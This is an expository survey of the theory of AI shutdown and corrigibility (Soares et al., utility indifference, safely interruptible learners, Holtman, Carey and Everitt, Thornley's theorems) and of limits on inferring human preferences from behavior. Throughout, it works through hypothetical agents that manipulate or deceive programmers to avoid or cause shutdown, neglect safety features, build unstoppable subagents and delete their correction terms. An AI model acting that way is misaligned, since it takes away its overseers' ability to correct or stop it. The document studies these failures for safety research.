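# No-go results on AI shutdown and on inferring human preferences, and the attempts to escape them

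## The two problems and the terms they need

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. Its negative results are proofs that no system or method can have all of a certain set of properties at once. One group of these proofs is about shutting down an AI agent, a program that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal. Under assumptions that look harmless, an agent with ordinary preferences will usually try either to stop people from shutting it down or to cause the shutdown itself. Another group is about inferring what a person wants from what they do. Because people make mistakes, even a complete record of a person's behavior isn't enough to determine what they wanted unless the observer assumes something about those mistakes beforehand.

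A simple case of the shutdown problem is a machine whose only job is to bring coffee. If someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen, no coffee arrives. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine therefore has a reason to guard its off switch, as long as it can work out that the switch can end the job early. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike its owner.

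The other problem is inferring people's preferences from their behavior. A person who eats cake every night may love cake and be content, or may be trying to lose weight and unable to resist. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but a good assistant would restock the fridge in the first case and keep cake out of the house in the second. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model can predict the smoker's behavior well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

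The two problems are connected because one way to get an agent to accept shutdown is to have it learn what people want, including when they want it off. If behavior alone cannot show what people want, this approach to shutdown also faces the problem of inferring preferences.

### No-go results, and what counts as an escape

A no-go result is a proof that no agent or method can satisfy all the conditions on a stated list at once. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty proved or proposed limits of this kind and sorts them by mechanism. It places the limits on deducing preferences under "indistinguishability", meaning that different inner workings give the same output, so no amount of output can show which one produced it. The shutdown theorems instead show that several properties a designer would like an agent to have are incompatible.

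Such a proof also shows how its conclusion could be avoided. If six conditions together imply that an agent will tamper with its off switch, then an agent that reliably leaves the switch alone must break at least one of the six. Thornley points out that an engineer who is 60 percent sure that an agent breaks one of the conditions can be at most 60 percent sure that it will leave the switch alone. Thornley therefore asks of each condition whether anyone could train a useful agent to break it, and whether breaking it would help. A quick review finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. A theorem can also depend on unstated assumptions, which makes some ways of avoiding its conclusion harder to see. Brcic and Yampolskiy found several theorems in their collection whose implicit assumptions limit where they apply.

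Giving up a premise is easy on paper, so a reply should be judged by what has to replace the premise. A reply *dissolves* a limit if giving up the premise leaves no comparable difficulty. It *relocates* the limit if the replacement is just as hard to specify, train or check.

Suppose engineers train the coffee machine to dislike tampering with its switch. That violates one of Thornley's conditions, which says that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself. But the machine must now recognize tampering in forms that never came up in training. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) points out that an agent is resisting shutdown if it delays it by manipulating its user, but not if it delays it by satisfying the user. The distinction depends on human preferences, which are complicated. So the difficulty has shifted from how the agent ranks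 outcomes to what counts as tampering.

Moving a difficulty can still be progress if the new one is easier to handle. Thornley's own proposal relies on the hypothesis that training instils simple conditions more readily than complicated ones. One simple condition is that an agent which always picks X over Y, and always picks Y over Z, also always picks X over Z. Stating and testing this condition doesn't require a theory of human values. Whether training instils the simple conditions that matter for shutdown is still an open empirical question, but turning a philosophical puzzle into an empirical question is some progress.

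### The shutdown problem and corrigibility

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same three requirements, but in a game where the machine's payoff is the satisfaction of human preferences.

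The agent must be competent because otherwise an inert object would meet the other requirements, and developers would go on building useful agents that nobody can switch off. It must not cause the shutdown button to be pressed because an agent that prefers to be off may misbehave on purpose until someone shuts it down. Complying with a shutdown request is also different from not interfering with the request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether AI agents comply once a shutdown request reaches them, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever making the request would get a perfect score.

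The problem arises only for agents with the means to interfere. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that it can be turned off and couldn't prevent it, so its goals don't affect whether it can be shut down. (Saying that a program "knows" or "wants" something is shorthand here, as it is for Thornley, for saying that it acts as if it did.) An agent with a web browser, a text channel and a reasonably accurate picture of its own situation could interfere by copying itself to a new server, or by making promises and threats.

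The shutdown problem comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who meant it as a small model of something larger. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. That takes in a good deal:

- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
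- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems, so that any successor is corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues wrote that shutdown shows these difficulties "in miniature". They did not expect their paper to lead anyone to fit real agents with literal buttons. An agent could solve the shutdown problem and still fall well short of corrigibility. For example, it might shut down without resisting when someone presses the button, but lie about its work until then. The line between the shutdown problem and corrigibility has also changed. Soares and colleagues' version of the shutdown problem lets an agent build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands. Thornley's three-part statement leaves out this requirement.

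*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) narrows the definition differently, to agents whose actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. It replaces the shutdown button with a shutdown request and drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent on course for catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Thorstad argues that theorems about agents in general do not show much about an agent that people have just emphatically warned of a disaster, so a correct result about the broad problem can leave the narrow one open.

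### Preferences, lotteries and gaps

The shutdown theorems describe agents by their preferences over trajectories and lotteries. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from the agent's start to its shutdown, or, informally, one possible life of the agent. Its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent usually doesn't know which trajectory it will get, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities represent the agent's own beliefs.

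Expected utility is the standard model of choice between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

For example, suppose the coffee machine assigns a utility of 1 to coffee on time, 0.95 to coffee a few minutes late, and 0 to no coffee, and puts the chance that someone will switch it off on the way at 20 percent. Going straight to the kitchen then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Disabling the switch first makes the coffee late but certain, for a utility of 0.95, so the machine disables the switch. If the chance of interruption were only 2 percent, going straight there would have an expected utility of 0.98, and the machine would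 leave the switch alone. The incentive to resist shutdown is common but depends on the stakes, and the theorems from 2015 onward give the conditions under which it prevails.

Two conditions on preference, transitivity and completeness, appear in nearly all of this work. An agent *weakly prefers* X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also weakly prefers X to Z. *Completeness* requires that the agent weakly prefer at least one of any two options to the other. An expected-utility agent satisfies both conditions because it assigns every option a number and ranks options by those numbers.

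Completeness is the more doubtful of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires it, because they think rationality governs the judgments a person holds and doesn't require a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists do impose the weaker condition that the missing preferences could be filled in without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

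If completeness can fail, an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It is *indifferent* if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a *preferential gap* if it weakly prefers neither to the other. The difference shows up when one option gets slightly better. If the agent was indifferent, even the smallest improvement makes it prefer the improved option. In a post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley illustrates this with two envelopes that hold three dollar bills each. If someone adds a fourth bill to one envelope, anybody will take that one.

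A gap in someone's preferences can remain after one of the options improves. In an example from Thornley's 2025 paper, a customer has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. The shop then adds chocolate chips to the mint. The customer clearly prefers this to plain mint, but still has no preference between it and pistachio. Utilities cannot represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both plain mint and mint with chips, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. Thornley attributes the problem to the utilities, since the customer's preferences don't seem strange.

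Some philosophers would not describe the customer this way, and Thornley avoids the dispute by treating preference as a technical term for behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. By this definition, the customer who sometimes takes pistachio and sometimes mint with chips, but never plain mint when mint with chips is available, has a gap. A single pair of options can't distinguish indifference from a gap, because the agent would sometimes choose each option in either case. Distinguishing them requires a third option that is better or worse than one of the pair.

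For shutdown, the options are a short life and a long one instead of two flavors. If an agent has complete preferences and no preference between the two, making the long life slightly better makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with a gap could still lack a preference after that improvement. The ice-cream customer's gap would close at some point (Thornley suggests raisins in the mint would do it), but an agent that must never care how long it runs needs a gap that no improvement can close.

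### Behavior and what lies behind it

The theorems about inferring preferences use some of the same machinery. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in every state. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action, and stands here for what the person wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the inference of a reward function from observed behavior. (Ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from rewards to behavior.)

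To get from wants to behavior, something has to turn the one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the *planner*: a map from reward functions to policies that holds all of a person's rationality and all of the person's biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

p(R) = π.

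An observer sees at most the policy π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward R. The contented cake eater has a reward for cake and a competent planner. The struggling dieter has a reward for losing weight and a planner that fails to resist cake. Both pairs produce the same π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more observation would not help tell the pairs apart.

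In practice, inverse reinforcement learning gets an answer by assuming a planner, usually one that always chooses the best action or does so with some random slips. But the dieter fails in the same direction every night, so a method that allows only for random slips will infer that the dieter's goal is to eat cake.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) gives the example of a person choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. Its model divides the person into a fast, automatic system, which values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, and a slow, deliberate system, which takes the person's diet into account and values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. Overruling the fast system takes effort, which subtracts ψ from the value of the choice. To the deliberate system, choosing kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ and choosing the donut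 is worth −1, so the person takes the kale only if ψ is no more than 2. If ψ is 3, the person always eats the donut and gets −1 each time. Software that models people as rational would infer that the donut is the person's goal. Peysakhovich shows that interventions based on this kind of error can leave the person worse off.

The model avoids the error because Peysakhovich specified which system represents the person's real preferences. Someone else might say that the person really wants the donut and picked up the worry about diet from other people, and the record of snacks would fit that reading too. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, meaning a claim about what counts as a person's preference, or as a mistake, that observed behavior cannot establish.

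## The 2015 shutdown theorems and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown problem for an expected-utility agent in a three-step model. First the agent takes an action, a₁. Then the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent has beliefs about how likely a press is after each first action, so it can see that some first actions make a press less likely.

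The programmers have two utility functions. The normal one, N, is their first attempt to state what the agent should do, and they want a shutdown button because they don't fully trust it. The other, S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine N and S into a single utility function U that meets five requirements. U should make the agent shut down after a press, give it no incentive to prevent a press, give it no incentive to cause one, and otherwise have it maximize N. Any subagents and successors that the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands.

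The obvious combination, U, scores the agent by N if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does. In the simplest case, S gives a fixed score c for shutting down after a press and a lower score for anything else. The agent will then obey the button, but the programmers still have to choose c. Under S alone, the value of c doesn't affect the agent's preferences, as long as shutting down scores higher than carrying on. Under U, it can matter because the agent compares c with the score it could get from N.

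### Too little reward for shutdown, or too much

Suppose the agent's default action is worth v if nobody presses the button, and the chance of that is p. The agent could instead deceive the programmers, which costs k and raises the chance of no press to p + d. The two actions have these expected utilities:

default: p·v + (1 − p)·c

deceive: (p + d)·(v − k) + (1 − p − d)·c

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

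d·(v − k − c) − p·k.

The first part is what the agent gains from an extra chance d of getting v − k instead of c. The second is what it wastes on deception in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. The agent deceives the programmers whenever the total is positive, which happens when

c < v − k − pk/d.

This is Theorem 1: if the reward for shutdown is low enough, the agent will pay to prevent a press. Theorem 2 is the mirror image. For an action that costs k and lowers the chance of no press to p − d, the same subtraction gives d·(c − v + k) − p·k, which is positive when

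c > v − k + pk/d.

So if the reward is high enough, the agent will pay to bring about its own shutdown. (Some later proposals deliberately build agents that want this.)

The space between the two thresholds can be narrow. Suppose the default action is worth 10, with an even chance of a button press, and manipulation lowers utility by 1 and changes the chance of no press to either 0.9 or 0.1.

| First action | Chance of no press | Value if no press | Expected utility |
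|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent a press | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Cause a press | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent prevents a press if c is below 7.75, causes one if c is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone only between those values. If manipulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to 9.775–10.025. The width of the range is proportional to the utility lost by manipulating, so the programmers have the least room for error in setting c with the agents that are best at manipulating them.

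A penalty for manipulation would widen the range but, like the coffee machine's trained dislike of tampering, might miss forms that nobody foresaw. Soares and colleagues add that an agent searching for such forms is dangerous even if the programmers expect the search to fail. They want an agent with no incentive to manipulate.

The two theorems cover one way of combining two utility functions in a very small model. Thornley's 2024 theorems are more general. Not every action that fits the formulas should be called manipulation. For example, an agent that takes extra care to make a subagent safe may reassure its programmers and so make them less likely to press the shutdown button.

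### Making the agent indifferent

In the example, setting c to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only as long as the agent's work is worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can achieve far more, it has a reason to prevent the button press, and if its prospects collapse, it has a reason to cause it. The programmers can't foresee every such change, so the agent itself has to compute the reward for shutdown.

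Armstrong had proposed a way to do this in *Utility indifference* (2010). In the motivating scenario, someone holds a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would neutralize the detonator first. Armstrong's method adjusts the AI's utility function to make it indifferent to the explosion. It considers all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when the explosives either go off or don't. For each world in which they go off, it subtracts the average utility of the explosion worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds without an explosion. Both groups now have the same average, so the chance of an explosion no longer affects any earlier decision. The programmers can make this adjustment without understanding the utility function.

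Armstrong recommended tying the explosives to something like a quantum measurement, partly so that the probability would stay constant. A button that people press is different, because the agent's first action can change the odds. Soares and colleagues adapted the method to this case by adding a correction term f(a₁) to the shutdown utility:

U = N if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a₁) if somebody does

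f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁]

Here E[N | no press; a₁] is the value the agent expects from N if it takes action a₁ and nobody presses the button. Adding this term compensates the agent for what it loses through a press. Subtracting what it expects to gain from S leaves it no reason to seek a press either.

Once someone has pressed the button, f(a₁) is a fixed number that the second action can't change. The agent therefore does whatever is best by S, and shuts down (Theorem 3). Before that, the agent has to consider both cases. If nobody presses, the first action is worth E[N | no press; a₁]. If somebody does, it is worth

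E[S | press; a₁] + E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁] = E[N | no press; a₁].

The S terms cancel, so the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed, and the probability of a press no longer affects it (Theorem 4). In the worked example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10. Manipulation is worth 9, or 9.9 if it uses up only 0.1 units of utility, however much it changes the probability of a press. The agent therefore won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

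As a result, until the agent learns whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes N and is certain that nobody will press it (Theorem 5).

### Two failures of indifference

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely on a shutdown command, but this would take slightly longer. Suppose the delay lowers the value of its work by 0.01, and S assigns −1,000 to a press that leaves the machines running and 0 to a press that stops them. If the agent skips the safety feature, its work is worth 10 without a press. With a press, it gets −1,000 from S and a correction of 10 + 1,000, again totaling 10. If it includes the feature, both cases are worth 9.99. It therefore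 skips the feature, and would do so however small the loss from the delay and however bad the runaway machines (Theorem 6).

The problem is that the correction subtracts E[S | press; a₁]. Anything that makes shutdown go worse lowers this term, which raises the correction and compensates the agent for the difference. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, draws the general lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." An agent that can rewrite its own code would also have no reason to keep its shutdown function.

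The failure also shows that two of the five requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximizer until someone presses the button can't also sacrifice N to keep its successors obedient. Soares and colleagues ask how much N an agent should sacrifice for this, and they reject "at all costs" because such an agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

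The other failure is that the agent will use the button to avoid bad news. In Soares and colleagues' example, N assigns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press; a₁] is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction still gives the agent 10. The agent builds the arm because doing so is worth 10 rather than 5, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

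An agent like this would take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in every case but the best one. If it couldn't reach the shutdown button, it might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button. If it expected its programmers to shut it down on hearing what it regarded as good news, it would have an incentive to change the programmers. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the action is evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis had criticized it as "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and colleagues borrow the phrase for the agent's behavior. They thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem, but that the neglect of shutdown behavior would be harder to fix.

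Arbital describes the same behavior in a related scheme, where the agent gives the case in which the button is pressed a weight of 25 percent, whatever the real odds. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then calculates that the chance of a hit has fallen to 25 percent.

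### Learners that ignore interruptions

Later work repaired parts of this. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error what earns reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, and the robot gets nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which its designers did not intend. A robot that could disable the switch might learn to do that instead.

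A learner is safely interruptible, in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. This depends on how the learner estimates the value of its actions. Q-learning, a standard method, assumes that the best available action will come next, even if an interruption forces a different one, so interruptions don't distort its estimates and it is safely interruptible without modification. Sarsa, another standard method, learns from the action that actually came next, so it can learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions. It becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update its estimate after an interruption with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs also require that attempts to interrupt the learner sometimes fail early in training,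 so that it can still explore.

Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They left open whether it holds for methods that search directly for a good policy. They also noted that an agent facing a scheduled interruption, say every night at two, should prepare for it, and that designing such an agent might take a completely different solution.

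These learners are safe because they behave as if a particular event could not happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this "ignorance", gives Q-learning as an example, and reports that it is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. According to Arbital, the approach probably would not carry over to an agent that understands its situation well enough to connect being shut down with failing at its goals. The 2016 results also assume an agent that doesn't modify itself, so they don't show whether an agent would keep its off switch or give one to its successors.

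### Events the agent cannot influence

The news-managing agent benefits from the button because it can make a press depend on the coin. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. They prove that an agent behaves the same way whether it treats such an event as impossible or receives a constant reward whenever the event happens. The button in the coin example is riggable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

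The running example is a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. People check one attendee in a hundred. A robot rewarded for both jobs gives everybody a wristband because it can then serve more drinks. Its average reward is 0.99 per attendee, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

One remedy makes the reward for drinks depend on whether the attendee would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. The robot can't influence this, so it stops handing out wristbands to increase later sales. But if a shutdown button works this way, people's actual behavior no longer controls the agent. The other remedy counts only cases in which a person happened to check the attendee's ID. This keeps people in control, but the designers must first find an event that tracks what they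 care about and that the agent can't affect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a corrective reward for switching an agent from one goal to another at a fixed time. The agent pursues the old goal as well as it can until the switch, then does the same for the new one. But it would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest making the correction very slightly incomplete, which would give the agent a small reason to leave it in place.

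### A correction computed at the moment of the press

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, changed the point from which the agent computes its compensation. Under the 2015 correction, the agent starts from its last action before the press and calculates what N would have been worth if nobody had pressed. Holtman's correction starts from the state of the world at the press. If the coin has already landed tails, the agent is compensated only for what it could still have earned, which is nothing. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching the toss.

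Holtman tested the correction in a simulated factory. Before people press the button, the agent earns 2 for each petrol car it makes; afterwards it loses 2 for each one. Electric cars always earn it 1. People press the button after six steps, unless the agent gives up some production to lobby for an earlier or later time. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay even when each effort postponed the press by only a tenth of a step. With the new correction, it didn't lobby in any run, including one where a single effort could have moved the press by five steps.

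The agent still neglected to prepare for the button press. In one simulation, a process would disable the electric-car line at step ten unless the agent built one car fewer at step three. The agent built the car anyway, and the factory stood idle soon after the press. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an agent pursuing S could no longer achieve a set minimum. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it creates no incentive to lobby. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car and saved the line. It also built a second petrol-car line that it could stop, whereas before it had been indifferent between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one.

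Holtman proved that the agent behaves as intended in a large class of possible worlds and concluded that it meets all five of the 2015 requirements, plus a sixth about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown. The weak point is the requirement about subagents. S counts only finished cars, so nothing in the agent's utility function discourages it from building an unstoppable subagent that makes petrol engines. Holtman assumes that capable agents will usually prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, since their own plans may change. This is a plausible expectation about agents in general, but it doesn't follow from the construction. The alternative is to penalize unstoppable subagents, which requires defining what a subagent is and what counts as stopping it. Holtman's example is a hobby club, subsidized by the agent, where people build petrol engines for fun. After the button is pressed,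 the agent would presumably end the subsidy, but it isn't obvious whether it should also disband the club.

The negative sign again created a bad incentive. In some worlds, Holtman's agent has reason to build a device that cripples electric-car production if it ever detects an agent running on S alone. No such agent ever exists, because the real one runs on the combined function, but the agent assumes one when it computes the subtracted part of its correction. The device makes that part smaller and the compensation larger. Holtman found this incentive while trying to complete the proof and removed it with a revised correction. The revised proof still assumes that the agent can always preserve its reward function without sacrificing utility. In a simulation where an outsider offered the agent free petrol cars for deleting the correction, six cars were enough to make it do so.

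Side effects also determine how an indifferent agent treats the button. Holtman's agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced a step's production by one percent, but interfered when doing so raised production by one percent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the same worry about a simple version of indifference, because an agent might find a slightly better use for the parts of its shutdown button. Holtman proposes making interference work against the agent's goals, for example by having the agent stop its normal work unless it keeps receiving signed messages from a remote center run by people.

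### Where the difficulty went

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what an agent would have to do for a shutdown button to protect the people using it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might open a new window when its user tries to leave, or it might steer the conversation so that the user never tries. They set three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the agent and all its subagents shut down whenever the person asks.
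- *Vigilance*: the person does ask whenever, on the information available to them, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not leave the person worse off than some neutral level. Otherwise, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

They proved that an agent that meets all three has an expected value for the person of at least that neutral level. Utility indifference guarantees a weaker form of this, and only under strong assumptions. The agent plans as if no shutdown request will come, so the guarantee assumes, among other things, that it still happens to keep itself able to shut down and happens to leave the person vigilant.

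Jessica Taylor's variant, causal indifference, drops most of the first assumption. It scores a plan by adding its value under N, assuming an outside intervention set the request to "continue", and its value under S, assuming an intervention set it to "shut down". The agent gains nothing by influencing the request but has to be ready for both, so it avoids building subagents that it can't stop. According to Arbital, such an agent might go wrong in other ways, because it ignores real correlations between the request and the rest of the world.

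Neither method ensures vigilance. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the person would prefer a shutdown half the time, but manipulation can keep them from asking for one, and it also helps the agent with its normal task. Both kinds of indifferent agent therefore manipulate the person and then obey whatever request arrives. The person's expected value is −¼, whereas shutting the agent down would have given them 0. Because the agent doesn't care whether the request comes, it won't manipulate the person to influence the request, but it also has no reason to keep them well informed.

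Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that imposes the three conditions directly. To apply it exactly, designers would need the person's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for that person. But designers who had that function could build an agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the algorithm closely enough with cruder methods, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools that detect lying, and penalties for irreversible side effects.

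Utility indifference solves the problem in Theorems 1 and 2. Nobody has to guess the right reward for shutdown, and the agent no longer gives anything up just to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. The remaining difficulty is specifying what counts as a complete shutdown, including for everything the agent has built or started, and when a person knows enough to ask for one. The second depends on what that person wants.

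## Thornley's three theorems on shutdown

The 2015 theorems apply to agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley replaces that assumption with a list of weaker ones, so his 2024 theorems cover more kinds of agent. The list is also more useful to engineers because each assumption plays a distinct role in a proof, so they can ask what would happen if an agent violated one assumption and satisfied the rest.

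Thornley calls this kind of work constructive decision theory. It studies how people want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way, whereas most decision theory studies how agents actually choose or how rational agents would choose. Thorstad notes that some theorists reject several of Thornley's assumptions as principles of rational choice. But even if a rational agent could violate an assumption, the objection works only if engineers can train a useful agent that violates it and leaves its shutdown button alone.

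### The First Theorem: acting on a preference about shutdown

In the First Theorem, the agent has three possible actions. If it leaves the button alone (Leave), it expects someone to press the button with probability g. It can also try to stop people from pressing the button (Prevent), which lowers the probability to f, or try to get them to press it (Cause), which raises the probability to h. So f < g < h.

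The action affects nothing except these probabilities. It costs no time or resources and doesn't change what happens after a press or after no press. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the agent's attitude to the button. Let P be the lottery the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U the lottery it expects if nobody does. The three actions are then

Prevent: f·P + (1 − f)·U

Leave: g·P + (1 − g)·U

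Cause: h·P + (1 − h)·U

The First Theorem is that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause, if the agent meets six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence*: how the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction*: the agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get after each action and judges the action accordingly.
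- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent may care whether someone presses the button, but it doesn't care whether it tried to influence this.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
- *Transitivity*, as defined earlier.
- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X (with Y otherwise) to a lower one.

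The theorem doesn't assume completeness, so it also applies to agents with preferential gaps, as long as they have a preference between U and P.

By Backward Induction, the agent treats its actions as the three lotteries above. A trajectory includes everything the agent did, so being shut down after Prevent is not quite the same outcome as being shut down after Leave. The proof in Thornley's appendix therefore distinguishes three versions of P and three of U. The agent doesn't care whether it attempted manipulation, so it is indifferent between corresponding trajectories, and the condition on shifted lotteries extends this indifference to whole lotteries. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers one version of U to the corresponding version of P, it prefers every version of U to the corresponding version of P.

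The three actions then differ only in their chances of U and P. Suppose f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Prevent gives a 90 percent chance of U, Leave gives 50 percent and Cause gives 10 percent. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers U to P ranks the actions in that order, and one that prefers P to U ranks them in the reverse order. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one, so the first agent chooses Prevent and the second chooses Cause.

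An agent that prefers to keep running, however slightly, will choose Prevent even if this only lowers the chance of a press from 50 to 49 percent, because in this setting it gives up nothing by trying.

### The Second Theorem: why useful agents have such preferences

Under the First Theorem, an agent with no preference between U and P has no reason to interfere with the button. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent with complete preferences will seldom lack such a preference.

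The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If an agent meets these conditions and has no preference between X and Y, then it ranks everything better than X above Y and everything worse than X below Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

The proof starts with Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. That is, it weakly prefers each to the other. If it strictly prefers some X⁺ to X, then it weakly prefers X⁺ to X and X to Y, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X⁺ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X⁺, then by Transitivity it would weakly prefer X to X⁺, because it weakly prefers X to Y. That would contradict its strict preference for X⁺ over X, so it strictly prefers X⁺ to Y. The other cases work the same way.

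Thornley applies this to an agent whose job is to discover facts. Such an agent isn't much use unless it prefers more facts to fewer, at least when it compares lives of the same length. Suppose that a short life and a long life can each yield 0 to 5 facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. If the agent has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3, 4 or 5 facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with 0 or 1. For each short life, there can therefore be at most one long life where the agent has no preference between the two. This means the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and has one in at least 30.

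The share of ties shrinks as the agent makes finer distinctions. If each life could yield any of 100 different totals, at most 100 of the 10,000 pairs could be ties. Thornley grants that a real agent could be useful without such exact preferences, since it only needs to usually prefer more facts. But an agent with many preferences between lives of the same length will still have many between lives of different lengths. The First Theorem implies that such an agent will often try to prevent or cause its shutdown.

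### The Third Theorem: what a patient agent will give up

In practice, manipulating a button takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its task. An agent with a preference about shutdown would still leave the button alone if manipulating it always took more of these resources than it was worth to the agent. The Third Theorem is about how much the agent is willing to give up.

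Thornley assumes that a number can represent how well the agent achieves its goals at each time step. He also assumes Pareto Indifference, which means that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if these numbers and the time of shutdown are the same, so a list of them can represent a trajectory. For example, ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory in which the agent finds 10 facts at step one and 10 at step two, and shuts down at step three because someone presses the button. The theorem's other assumptions are Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity.

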